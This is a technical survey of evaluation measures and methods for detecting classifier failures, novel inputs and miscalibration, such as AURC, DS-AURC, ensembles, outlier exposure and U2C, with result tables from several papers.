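*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that research on detecting a classifier's failures should use one test for all of them. Researchers in misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective prediction and uncertainty often say their purpose is to detect failures, but each field uses its own measures and baselines. OOD tests check whether a score identifies "outliers", regardless of whether the network's answer is right. People can disagree about whether a cat photographed in thick fog is an outlier, but a labelled test set shows whether the network classified it correctly.

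They recommend AURC because it accounts for both the ranking of answers and the classifier's accuracy. This matters when a confidence method changes the classifier itself. ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to estimate the probability of the true class, had a better AUROC for separating right from wrong answers than the softmax score averaged over dropout samples. But dropout made the network more accurate, which left fewer errors to detect. On CIFAR-100, dropout had the better AURC, 0.067 against 0.073.

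Jaeger and colleagues then compared scores from all four fields on six image datasets, using distorted photos, new subtypes of the trained classes and novel classes. No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the whole range. The table gives AURC × 1,000 for Vision Transformers pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100. Lower is better:

| Test inputs | Softmax score | Mahalanobis distance |
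|---|---|---|
| Familiar photos | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| New subtypes, with CIFAR-100 classes merged into broader groups | 70.0 | 158 |
| Distorted photos | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Novel: CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| Novel: house numbers | 456 | 470 |
| Novel: TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |

The softmax score is better in the first three rows, where the trained classes still apply. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that OOD detectors were better on far-OOD inputs and that this advantage vanished on near-OOD inputs. These figures are less clear-cut, because the Mahalanobis distance does better on CIFAR-10, which is near-OOD here, and worse on house numbers, which are far-OOD. The Mahalanobis distance's lead on TinyImageNet is also hard to interpret, because those photos come from ImageNet, which the network was pretrained on.

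For novel classes, they remove the familiar inputs that the network misclassifies, so that the result depends on the novel inputs and not on ordinary errors. This is reasonable for studying novelty, but a real stream contains both. Applying four different tests to the scores in the 100-input example shows how much this choice matters:

| Test | Inputs that should score high | Inputs that should score low | AUROC |
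|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | 64 right answers | 36 wrong answers to familiar inputs | 0.60 |
| OOD detection | All 100 familiar inputs | 100 novel inputs | 0.80 |
| Novel classes, ordinary errors removed | 64 right answers | 100 novel inputs | 0.84 |
| All failures | 64 right answers | 36 wrong answers and 100 novel inputs | 0.78 |

The AUROC for all failures, 0.78, is close to the one for OOD detection because most of the failures are novel inputs. If novel inputs were rare, it would be close to 0.60. A combined AUROC therefore depends on the share of novel inputs, unlike the usual AUROC for OOD detection.

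### How much should a confident mistake count?

Some of the same researchers later criticised AURC itself. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that it gives far too much weight to errors with very high scores. AURC is based on the error rate among accepted inputs, so if the highest-scoring answer is wrong, the curve starts at 100% and stays high until the classifier has answered many more inputs.

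They propose dividing the accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead, and call the area under the resulting curve AUGRC. For the earlier example of four animal photos with one wrong answer, the two measures compare as follows:

| Rank of the wrong answer | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Third highest | 0.146 | 0.125 |
| Second highest | 0.271 | 0.188 |
| Highest | 0.521 | 0.250 |

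Moving a mistake up one rank in confidence always adds the same amount to AUGRC, but it adds more to AURC the higher the mistake already ranks. In a benchmark of 13 confidence scores, using AUGRC instead of AURC substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of six datasets. AURC is still useful for someone who cares most about very confident mistakes, but the choice of metric may change how methods compare.

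Traub and colleagues also advise against comparing selective classifiers by the Brier score or the negative log-likelihood. Both metrics combine calibration with how well the scores rank predictions, and neither applies to a score that isn't a probability.

### Two scores with two thresholds

Li and colleagues agree that a test should include every kind of failure, but argue that a single score is not enough. A score that detects novel inputs well can be poor at finding wrong answers, so they use one score for novelty and another for correctness, and accept an answer only if each score passes its own threshold.

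Their measure DS-F1, where DS stands for "double scoring", combines two quantities. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, counting every accepted novel input as an error. Recall is the share of all familiar inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. With R right answers accepted, A inputs accepted in total and N familiar inputs, the F1 score is

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2R}{A + N}$$

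DS-F1 is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds. In the 100-input example, the best single threshold accepts the higher-scoring group, which contains 56 right answers out of 100 inputs, so F1 is 112/200 = 0.56. Suppose a second score rejects 18 of the 20 novel inputs in that group but also two right answers. The system then accepts 80 inputs with 54 right answers, and F1 rises to 108/180 = 0.60.

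DS-AURC covers the whole range of thresholds. For each share of familiar inputs accepted, it takes the pair of thresholds with the lowest error rate among accepted inputs, again counting novel inputs as errors. It is the area under the resulting curve. Li and colleagues tested it with the softmax score as the measure of correctness and various OOD scores as the measure of novelty. The table gives DS-AURC × 1,000, and lower is better:

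| Network and training data | Novel inputs | Softmax score alone | With ReAct | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 202 | 200 | 202 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 368 | 331 | 355 |
| DeiT-B (a Vision Transformer), ImageNet | Near-OOD | 241 | 239 | 226 |
| DeiT-B (a Vision Transformer), ImageNet | Far-OOD | 98 | 93 | 77 |
| DINOv3 (a large pretrained transformer), ImageNet | Near-OOD | 168 | 146 | 155 |
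| DINOv3 (a large pretrained transformer), ImageNet | Far-OOD | 48 | 39 | 40 |

For the ResNet-18, adding ReAct reduces DS-AURC by about 10% on far-OOD inputs but only 1% on near-OOD inputs. This fits the paper's conclusion that OOD scores help much more with far-OOD inputs. But for DINOv3, ReAct reduces DS-AURC by 18% on far-OOD and 13% on near-OOD inputs, so the near-OOD gain isn't small for the strongest network. DS-F1 changes less. For the ResNet-18, it rises from 57.0% to 58.4% on far-OOD inputs and stays at 67.4% on near-OOD inputs.

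Two scores can't do worse than one on these measures, because setting one threshold low enough to accept everything leaves a single-score detector. Matching or beating single scoring is therefore not evidence in favour of double scoring, although the size of the gain can be.

Both measures also use the best thresholds for the test set, which a real user wouldn't know. Li and colleagues checked this by choosing thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the novel inputs, then testing them with MNIST digits as the novel inputs:

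| Scores used | F1 with thresholds chosen beforehand | F1 with the best thresholds for the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

With thresholds chosen beforehand, using both scores still gave the best result, but the advantage over ReAct alone was only 1.1 percentage points. Not knowing the best thresholds lowered the result by 5.9 points, so in this test choosing good thresholds mattered more than adding a second score. For the softmax score in the pair, the threshold chosen beforehand was 0.927, while the best one for the test set was 0.371.

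The results also depend on how many novel inputs the test contains. If the example had 10 novel inputs instead of 100, split between the groups in the same proportions, the best F1 for a single score would rise from 0.56 to 0.62 with the same network. Figures from benchmarks with different proportions of novel inputs are therefore not comparable.

### Is calibration defined when the share of novel inputs is unknown?

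One objection to joint evaluation is that calibration on an open-ended stream has no definite meaning. The correct probability at each score depends on what the novel inputs look like and how common they are, and a developer usually doesn't know how common they are before deployment. In the example with equal numbers of familiar and novel inputs, suppose the novel inputs closely resemble the trained classes, so only 30% of them get the lower score instead of 80%. Accuracy is then 37% in the higher-scoring group and 16% in the lower-scoring group, instead of 56% and 8%.

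The objection is correct about any single calibrated value, but a score calibrated on familiar inputs still gives useful information. As long as the familiar inputs don't change, novel inputs can only lower the accuracy at each score. A calibrated 0.70 then means the answer is right at most 70% of the time. A developer can also report accuracy for several assumed shares and kinds of novel input, as in the table above, and let the user choose the most realistic case.

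Another reply is to estimate the share of novel inputs from the stream. In the original example, 20% of familiar inputs and 80% of novel inputs get the lower score, so if 26% of a stream gets the lower score, about 10% of it should be novel. This works only if both percentages still hold. If fog raises the share of familiar inputs with the lower score from 20% to 26%, the estimate will be 10% even when there are no novel inputs.

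Research on a related problem suggests that such estimates are unreliable under realistic changes. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten algorithms that predict a trained model's accuracy on unlabelled data from changed conditions. One of them learns a confidence threshold from labelled data and uses the share of new inputs above it as the predicted accuracy. Across 1,444 models and 29 datasets, most of the algorithms worked well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural changes, such as a new camera location or background. This evidence is indirect because the study concerns accuracy under such changes, not the share of novel classes.

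Developers can also give up calibrated probabilities and aim only for detection, as Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020) explicitly do in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*. During training, they multiply the distances that serve as logits by 10, then remove this factor before using the network, which makes its probabilities almost uniform. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the average AUROC from 0.919 to 0.973, while accuracy stayed at about 95%. With nearly uniform probabilities at that accuracy, the network must be severely underconfident.

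Even then, the share of novel inputs matters when choosing a threshold. Macêdo and colleagues report, among other measures, the largest share of inputs that a threshold can sort correctly into familiar and novel, assuming both are equally common. In the 100-input example, this is 80%. But if only 1% of inputs are novel, accepting everything sorts 99% of them correctly, so maximizing this share would mean never rejecting anything. Avoiding this result requires deciding how much each kind of mistake matters.

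### What a joint report should contain

A joint report should start with the network's accuracy and its calibration on familiar inputs, before and after any scaling. It should then measure calibration on altered inputs of the same classes, because Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on familiar data often doesn't carry over to them. It should report ECE alongside a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, since a constant score can have an ECE of zero.

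Evaluations need to report misclassification detection and OOD detection separately, with separate results for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. A combined measure such as AURC, AUGRC or DS-AURC can then show how the whole system performs, provided the report states how many novel inputs the test contained. Repeating the calculation for several proportions of novel inputs, including one close to the proportion expected in deployment, is better still.

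The report should also say which data the developer used to choose the thresholds and other settings, and give the results with those settings fixed. The novel inputs used to choose the settings should differ from those in the test. For at least one threshold, the report should list how many right answers, wrong answers and novel inputs the system accepts, so that users can weigh each kind of error by how much it matters to them.

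Rounding can also make a softmax baseline look worse than it is. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic caused rounding errors in 82% of the softmax scores of a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 for separating right answers from wrong ones. They recommend using 64-bit logits or applying temperature scaling before the softmax.

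## Which methods do well on both calibration and detection?

Deep ensembles have the best evidence for improving both calibration and OOD detection, although the gain in detection is small. Methods with larger detection gains usually need extra training data or a second score for novelty, and some make the softmax score less well calibrated. Few studies measure ECE and AUROC on the same networks, and many results come from the teams that developed the methods.

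### Why averaging several networks helps both

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. For each input, the user averages their class probabilities. Suppose three networks classify photos as "cat", "dog" or "horse". If all three give a dog photo 0.90 for "dog", the average is also 0.90. For a truck photo, suppose one gives 0.90 to "cat", another to "dog" and the third to "horse", and each splits the remaining 0.10 equally between the other two classes. The average is then one third for each class, so the ensemble gives the truck the lowest possible score even though each network was confident.

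With M networks, write $p_k^{(m)}$ for the probability that network m gives to class k. Then

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

The ensemble's score can't exceed the average score of its members, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the top class. This drop helps detection if the members disagree more about novel inputs than about familiar ones. It also reduces overconfidence, because scores fall while accuracy usually rises. But if the members are already calibrated or underconfident, the same drop makes calibration worse.

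Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, tested this with UIMNET, a benchmark built from ImageNet. They grouped the 1,000 classes by visual similarity, trained on 266 of them and used 266 dissimilar ones as novel. All the photos come from the same collection, so a detector can't simply recognise a different dataset. Each ensemble combined five networks with different training settings. The figures are for ResNet-50 networks without temperature scaling, with softmax entropy as the detection score:

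| Training method | ECE, one network | ECE, five networks | AUROC, one network | AUROC, five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0% | 3.0% | 0.869 | 0.874 |
| Dropout | 5.4% | 3.0% | 0.859 | 0.872 |
| Mixup | 3.7% | 7.3% | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Softened labels | 3.5% | 13.1% | 0.843 | 0.856 |
| MIMO | 5.0% | 5.7% | 0.871 | 0.858 |

Ensembling ordinary networks improved both calibration and detection, though the AUROC rose by only 0.005. The true gain is probably larger. Two other methods in the study differ from ordinary training only in an add-on that these measurements don't use, so their results serve as repeats of the same experiment. Averaged over all three methods, ensembling raised the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.872 and lowered the ECE from 5.2% to 3.0%.

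Mixup and softened labels gave single networks a lower ECE than ordinary training, but ensembles of these networks had a much higher ECE. The inequality predicts this for networks that are no longer overconfident. Combining two methods that each improve calibration can therefore make calibration worse.

MIMO trains one network to classify several images at once. At test time, the network receives the same photo as every input and averages its predictions, so it uses close to the computation of a single ordinary network. A single MIMO network detected novel photos about as well as the ordinary ensemble. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar validation photos, it rejected 40% of the novel ones, and the ensemble rejected 38%. However, its ECE was no better than an ordinary single network's.

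Belghazi and Lopez-Paz recommended either a single MIMO network or an ensemble of ordinary networks with temperature scaling. Their results give little reason to scale the ensemble, since scaling lowered its AUROC from 0.874 to 0.864 and left the ECE about the same, at 3.4%.

Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that ensembles did well on distorted photos and on a mixture of familiar and novel texts. The main drawback is that an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

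### Training on examples of novel inputs

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, teaches a network to give low scores to inputs outside its classes. It needs a large auxiliary dataset of such inputs, called outliers. For a familiar image x with label y and an outlier u, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) \;+\; \lambda\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(u)\right)$$

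The first term is the ordinary loss. The second, weighted by λ, is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. If a truck photo in the auxiliary dataset produces the logits 3, 1 and 0, the second term is 1.84. Equal probabilities would reduce it to log 3, or 1.10.

The second term in the outlier exposure loss does not make the scores of familiar images match their accuracy. Lee and Cheon found that outlier exposure worsened calibration on all three of their datasets.

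Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added a term meant to prevent this. They first train the network in the ordinary way and record its training accuracy A, then fine-tune it with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda_1\left(A - \bar{s}\right)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{u}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\frac{1}{K} - p_k(u)\right|$$

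where $\bar{s}$ is the average softmax score on the training images. The second term pulls this average towards the accuracy. The third replaces the outlier term of the original method with the sum of the distances from equal probabilities.

They fine-tuned Wide ResNets with a collection of 80 million tiny images as outliers, and tested the softmax score on eight other sets of novel inputs:

| Training data | Loss | Accuracy | AUROC |
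|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.7% | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-10 | With outlier term | 92.7% | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 | With outlier and confidence terms | 93.9% | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 75.7% | 0.731 |
| CIFAR-100 | With outlier term | 71.3% | 0.916 |
| CIFAR-100 | With outlier and confidence terms | 73.1% | 0.918 |

The improvement in detection is large. The full new loss did better than the original outlier exposure loss, which reached 0.978 on CIFAR-10 and 0.879 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, nearly all of the advantage came from the new outlier term, while the confidence term mainly recovered some of the lost accuracy. The remaining loss of accuracy, which Papadopoulos and colleagues call insignificant, is still 2.6 percentage points on CIFAR-100.

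These experiments measured accuracy and detection, not ECE, and the confidence term may not ensure calibration, for two reasons. First, the term uses accuracy on the training images, which is often much higher than accuracy on new ones. If a network gets 99% of its training images right but only 75% of new images, the term pushes scores toward 0.99. Second, the term controls only the average score. A network that scores half its images at 1.00 and half at 0.88 averages 0.94, whatever its accuracy in each half.

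Outliers help less when the novel inputs resemble the training data. With the full loss, the AUROC was 0.996 for a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, but 0.787 for a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10 photos.

### Augmentation, SURE+ and pretrained networks

PixMix improved both calibration and the detection of unusual inputs in the 2022 paper that introduced it. It repeatedly blends each training photo with fractals and other intricate patterns but keeps the photo's label, so the network has to recognise the object despite unfamiliar structure in the image. This gives the training data some of the variety of an outlier dataset without using one.

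A 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, who proposed using separate scores for novelty and correctness, gives less consistent support. It also tests their own training recipe, SURE+, which combines several existing techniques:

- Mixup and a version of PixMix, both used alongside the original images.
- An optimiser that looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss.
- A running average of the weights during training, with the network's normalisation statistics recomputed for the averaged weights.

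SURE+ simplifies an earlier recipe called SURE, which its developers designed to find wrong answers on familiar inputs. The table gives DS-AURC × 1,000, the measure of combined failures described earlier, for near-OOD and then far-OOD inputs. Lower is better. The CIFAR-100 columns use the softmax score alone, and the ImageNet columns combine it with the Mahalanobis distance:

| Training | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy | DS-AURC, near and far | DINOv3 on ImageNet, accuracy | DS-AURC, near and far |
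|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 202, 368 | 86.9% | 155, 40 |
| PixMix | 77.2% | 210, 374 | 87.3% | 140, 37 |
| SURE | 80.6% | 199, 393 | 87.9% | 156, 37 |
| SURE+ | 81.7% | 173, 314 | 88.5% | 155, 34 |

On CIFAR-100, PixMix was slightly worse than ordinary training, while SURE+ was clearly better than both. On ImageNet, SURE+ did best on far-OOD inputs, but PixMix did better than SURE+ on near-OOD inputs. The paper describes SURE+ as consistently the best, which the near-OOD results don't support.

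Not every SURE+ component helps on its own, either. Switching to a running average of the weights worsened the far-OOD result on CIFAR-100 from 352 to 420 (lower is better), and recomputing the normalisation statistics brought it back to 356. Changing the optimiser then raised it to 368, and adding the version of PixMix lowered it to 314.

Part of the benefit of SURE+ comes from its higher accuracy, because DS-AURC counts wrong answers as well as accepted novel inputs. DS-AURC depends only on how the scores rank inputs, so these results don't show whether SURE+ is well calibrated.

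A large pretrained network may help more than a new training recipe. In the joint test described earlier, DINOv3 did much better than the smaller DeiT-B, even with ordinary fine-tuning and the softmax score alone. Roschewitz and colleagues found in 2025 that networks built on foundation models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. The two experiments used different networks, so they don't show how much one pretrained network would gain on both measures.

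### Limiting the length of the logits

LogitNorm, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, prevents a network from lowering its training loss simply by making its logits larger. It divides the logits z by their length before computing the loss:

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp\left(z_y/(\tau\|z\|)\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\left(z_k/(\tau\|z\|)\right)}$$

Under the ordinary loss, a network that correctly classifies a cat photo with logits 3, 1 and 0 would get a lower loss by doubling them to 6, 2 and 0. LogitNorm gives both sets of logits the same loss because they point in the same direction. The network can reduce that loss only by changing the proportions between its logits.

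The constant τ limits how confident the network can appear during training. The largest possible gap between the top logit and all the others, after normalisation, is $\sqrt{K/(K-1)}/\tau$, so the highest possible training score is

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}}\right)}$$

With ten classes, this limit is 0.24 at τ = 1 and 0.9998 at τ = 0.1, so a small τ is needed to fit the training labels closely.

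Preventing overconfidence doesn't ensure calibration. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, trained a ResNet-50 with LogitNorm on CIFAR-100. The network was right 69.9% of the time but had an ECE of 67.8%, compared with 6.0% for ordinary training. Its average score must have been about 0.02, barely above the minimum of 0.01. Such extreme underconfidence can arise when training leaves the logits very small. A temperature well below 1 might correct much of it.

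The comparison by Zhu and colleagues showed that LogitNorm can also make wrong answers harder to find. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) treats feature collapse as a defect of LogitNorm and extends the method by making the loss depend on distances in feature space as well. The extension is meant to improve both calibration and detection, and to let users combine the trained network with a wider range of detection scores.

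### Measuring distance from the training data

Mukhoti and colleagues keep the softmax score for familiar inputs and detect novelty with a separate density estimate. After training, they fit a bell-shaped cluster to the feature vectors of each class:

$$q(h) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of images in class c, $\mu_c$ is the average of their features, and $\Sigma_c$ describes how the features spread around that average. A low density q(h) means few training images have similar features. A blurred photo that could be a cat or a dog may have a low softmax score and a high density, while a truck should have a low density. Since the density doesn't alter the softmax, users can calibrate the softmax score with temperature scaling without changing detection.

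The density worked extremely well on ambiguous digits but gave mixed results on CIFAR-100. In an independent, larger-scale test on UIMNET, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz couldn't get competitive results from it, and suggested that having 266 classes makes the problem difficult. Another likely reason is that they fitted the clusters on a validation set with only about 130 photos per class. Describing fully how one class spreads across a ResNet-50's 2,048 features takes about 2.1 million numbers, far more than 130 photos can determine.

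SNGP, short for spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, instead builds distance into the softmax score. Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2020. They replaced the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model that estimates a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ along with each logit. The variance grows as the features move away from those of the training images, and SNGP uses it to shrink the logits:

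$$\tilde{z}_k = \frac{z_k}{\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\sigma^2(x)}}$$

This acts like a temperature that rises with distance. With λ = 0.39, a common choice, two photos with the same logits of 3, 1 and 0 can get different scores. If one is close to the training data and has a variance of 0.1, it scores 0.84, while one that is far away and has a variance of 10 scores 0.60. An ordinary softmax would give both 0.84.

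The last layer can measure distance only if the earlier layers preserve it. If they map a truck to the same features as a cat, the variance for the truck will be low. SNGP therefore uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Together with the shortcut connections in a residual network, this keeps different inputs from ending up too close together or too far apart.

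Belghazi and Lopez-Paz tested spectral normalisation by itself and found no benefit. For a single ordinary network, the AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.858 and the ECE rose from 5.0% to 5.4%. Both barely changed for the ensemble. This is evidence against relying on spectral normalisation alone, but the test didn't include the Gaussian process layer, which contributes most of SNGP's benefit.

### Combining a softmax score with a novelty score

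SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis introduced in 2022, combines the softmax score s with a second score r that tends to be higher for familiar inputs, such as the size of the feature vector:

$$\text{SIRC} = -(1-s)\left(1+\exp\left(-b\,(r-a)\right)\right)$$

The constants a and b come from the average and spread of r on familiar inputs, so SIRC needs no novel examples. When r is well above a, the second bracket is close to 1 and SIRC ranks inputs almost exactly as the softmax score does. When r is below a, the bracket grows and lowers the result.

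Suppose a cat photo has a softmax score of 0.90 and b(r − a) = 3. Its SIRC score is −0.1 × 1.05 = −0.105. A truck photo, the novel input, has a higher softmax score of 0.95, but b(r − a) = −2, so its SIRC score is −0.05 × 8.39 = −0.42. SIRC correctly ranks the truck below the cat. But if the truck's softmax score were 0.999, its SIRC score would be −0.008, and it would rank above the cat. SIRC can therefore still rank a novel input too high when its softmax score is extremely high.

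Li and colleagues tested SIRC on mixtures of familiar and novel inputs, counting every accepted novel input as an error. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, SIRC improved AURC × 1,000 from 203 to 199 on near-OOD inputs and from 368 to 355 on far-OOD inputs. For DeiT-B on ImageNet, it slightly worsened the results, from 241 to 245 and from 98 to 102. SIRC scores aren't probabilities, but users can report the calibrated softmax score alongside them.

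### One probability for every class and for novelty

A system with two separate scores usually rejects an input if the novelty score passes a threshold, and otherwise reports the softmax probabilities. In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) object that such a system always accepts or rejects with complete confidence, and may reject an unusual photo that the network could classify easily. Their method, U2C, adds "novel" as one more class in the softmax.

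U2C takes any novelty score u(x) that is higher for less familiar inputs, and needs only labelled familiar images:

1. Fit the usual temperature T on a validation set.
2. Find the 5% of validation images with the highest novelty scores and change their labels to "novel".
3. Fit a function g that turns the novelty score into an extra logit, choosing it to minimise the loss on the relabelled images.

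The probability that an input is novel is then

$$P(\text{novel} \mid x) = \frac{\exp(g(u(x)))}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(z_k/T)+\exp(g(u(x)))}$$

If the scaled logits for cat, dog and horse are 3, 1 and 0, and the extra logit for novel inputs is 2, the probabilities are 0.64 for cat, 0.09 for dog, 0.03 for horse and 0.24 for novel. If the extra logit rises to 4, the probability of novel rises to 0.70 and that of cat falls to 0.26.

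The table compares U2C with a fixed threshold on ImageNet, using the maximum logit to measure novelty. For the novel sets, the error rate is the share of inputs that the system fails to reject:

| Test images | Error, threshold | Error, U2C | ECE, threshold | ECE, U2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photos | 25.2% | 25.4% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| Distorted photos | 67.7% | 68.2% | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| NINCO (near-OOD) | 77.2% | 75.0% | 40.3% | 37.0% |
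| SSB-hard (near-OOD) | 84.8% | 83.1% | 51.8% | 49.4% |
| iNaturalist (far-OOD) | 51.8% | 48.3% | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Textures (far-OOD) | 52.9% | 50.0% | 29.8% | 25.7% |

U2C improved calibration on every set here and rejected more novel photos, but made slightly more errors on familiar ones. Its ECE on NINCO was still 37%, which is far from calibrated. The method learns to recognize novelty from unusual familiar photos, which it treats as 5% of the stream. Real novel inputs may look different and be more or less common.

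The choice of novelty score made a much larger difference than U2C did. With the Mahalanobis distance and a fixed threshold, the system accepted only 31% of NINCO images. Part of this advantage may come from also rejecting too many familiar photos. The system's error was 24.9% on the validation photos used to set the threshold but 34.1% on other familiar photos, which suggests that the threshold didn't transfer to them.

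Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also identify when U2C should do worse than a threshold. U2C accepts any input whose largest scaled logit exceeds the extra logit, even if the input's novelty score is very high. In ReLU networks, the logits can grow without limit far from the training data, so U2C may accept very distant inputs unless the extra logit grows faster.

### Refining first or calibrating during training

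Recalibration can correct the values of a network's scores but can't add information that the scores lack. In *Rethinking Early Stopping: Refine, Then Calibrate*, Berta and colleagues therefore stop training at the point where the validation loss would be lowest after temperature scaling, even if the unscaled scores are badly calibrated there. They then apply the scaling. This adds little computation, but it concerns familiar inputs and doesn't directly improve detection.

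RefCal, the method that Hebbalaguppe and colleagues propose, follows the same order with a more demanding first stage. It trains the network's features for 1,000 epochs with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. It then freezes the features and trains a linear classifier for 100 epochs with a calibration method of the user's choice. The table shows ResNet-50 results for several calibration methods without and with RefCal. The two measures come from networks trained on different datasets:

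| Calibration method | ECE on CIFAR-100, without | With RefCal | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against house numbers, without | With RefCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.959 | 0.975 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.0% | 6.6% | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| Label smoothing | 11.0% | 9.2% | 0.926 | 0.971 |
| Margin-based label smoothing | 4.8% | 8.5% | 0.964 | 0.972 |
| MMCE, a training penalty on calibration error | 8.7% | 8.4% | 0.983 | 0.973 |

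RefCal usually improved both measures, but it worsened the ECE with margin-based label smoothing and the AUROC with MMCE. With mixup, the ECE rose from 5.5% to 27.0%. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations are difficult. House numbers are an easy far-OOD test for a CIFAR-10 network, so the results don't show whether RefCal helps detect novel photos that resemble the training images.

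Their evidence for better refinement is harder to interpret because they measure it with an AUC that they define in one place as the separation of right from wrong answers and in another as the separation of classes. They report an AUC of 98.3% for an ordinary CIFAR-100 network. Zhu and colleagues measured 84.9% for separating right from wrong answers on that dataset, so the higher figure probably describes the separation of classes.

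Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, instead calibrate the network while it trains. Their method, COG, treats part of the network as a calibrator and updates it with a lower learning rate than the rest. The calibrator can be a temperature or an extra layer, but the network's existing last layer worked about as well. Using the last layer requires no extra parameters or separate calibration data. The only new setting is the calibrator's learning rate.

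COG is presented as a game in which the calibrator moves slowly and the rest of the network adapts to it. In practice, both parts minimise the same loss on the same training images, so the simplest version is ordinary training with a last layer that learns more slowly. This may reduce overconfidence by slowing the growth of the last layer's weights, since larger weights scale up the logits.

Kalampalikis and colleagues trained ResNet-101 networks on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The COG versions generally matched or beat the corresponding post-training methods on accuracy, Brier score and negative log-likelihood. One exception was matrix scaling, which recalibrates the logits with a full matrix. It did better on CIFAR-10 when fitted after training, but failed to converge on CIFAR-100. The COG loss doesn't use novel inputs, so better calibration alone is no reason to expect better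 detection.

### Comparison of the methods

The effects in this table are relative to ordinary training or a plain softmax score. They come from studies that used different networks and different novel inputs, so the rows don't form a ranking.

| Method | Effect on ECE | Effect on OOD AUROC | Requirements | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Lower if the members are overconfident | Slightly higher | Several networks to train and run | Can make members that aren't overconfident underconfident |
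| Outlier exposure | Higher in Lee and Cheon's tests | Higher | A large set of outliers | Can harm calibration |
| Outlier exposure with confidence control | Intended to be lower | Much higher on average | Outliers and two extra weights to tune | Loses accuracy and controls only the average score |
| PixMix | Lower in its developers' tests | Higher in its developers' tests | Fractals and similar patterns | Mixed results in a later joint test |
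| Large pretrained network | Usually lower | Usually higher | Access to a suitable network | Pretraining data may include the "novel" inputs |
| LogitNorm | Can be much higher without rescaling | Intended to be higher | Retraining and a choice of τ | Can make wrong answers harder to find |
| Feature density beside the softmax | Softmax ECE unchanged | Higher or lower | Enough images per class to fit the clusters | Failed on UIMNET |
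| SNGP | Intended to be lower | Intended to be higher | A new last layer and spectral normalisation | Depends on features that preserve distance |
| SIRC | Softmax ECE unchanged | Small gains or losses in joint AURC | A second score and familiar inputs | Can't correct extremely high softmax scores |
| U2C | Lower in most tests | More novel inputs rejected in most tests | A novelty score and labelled familiar inputs | Treats unusual familiar inputs as examples of novelty |
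| SURE+ | Not measured by DS-AURC | Better joint DS-AURC in most tests | A full training recipe | Part of the gain comes from higher accuracy |
| RefCal | Lower in most combinations on CIFAR-100 | Higher in most combinations on house numbers | Long contrastive training | Some calibration methods combine badly with it |
| COG | Competitive with calibration after training | Not part of its training objective | One extra learning rate | Doesn't train the network to recognise novelty |

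## Do the findings hold for vision-language and language models?

Scores from vision-language models and language models can also be badly calibrated but still rank inputs usefully. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can detect novel photos using scores that are useless as probabilities. Chat models are often overconfident, but their answer probabilities still help separate right answers from wrong ones. There is much less evidence that these probabilities detect unfamiliar questions, partly because it is hard to determine what is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the web.

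### How a list of class names becomes a softmax score

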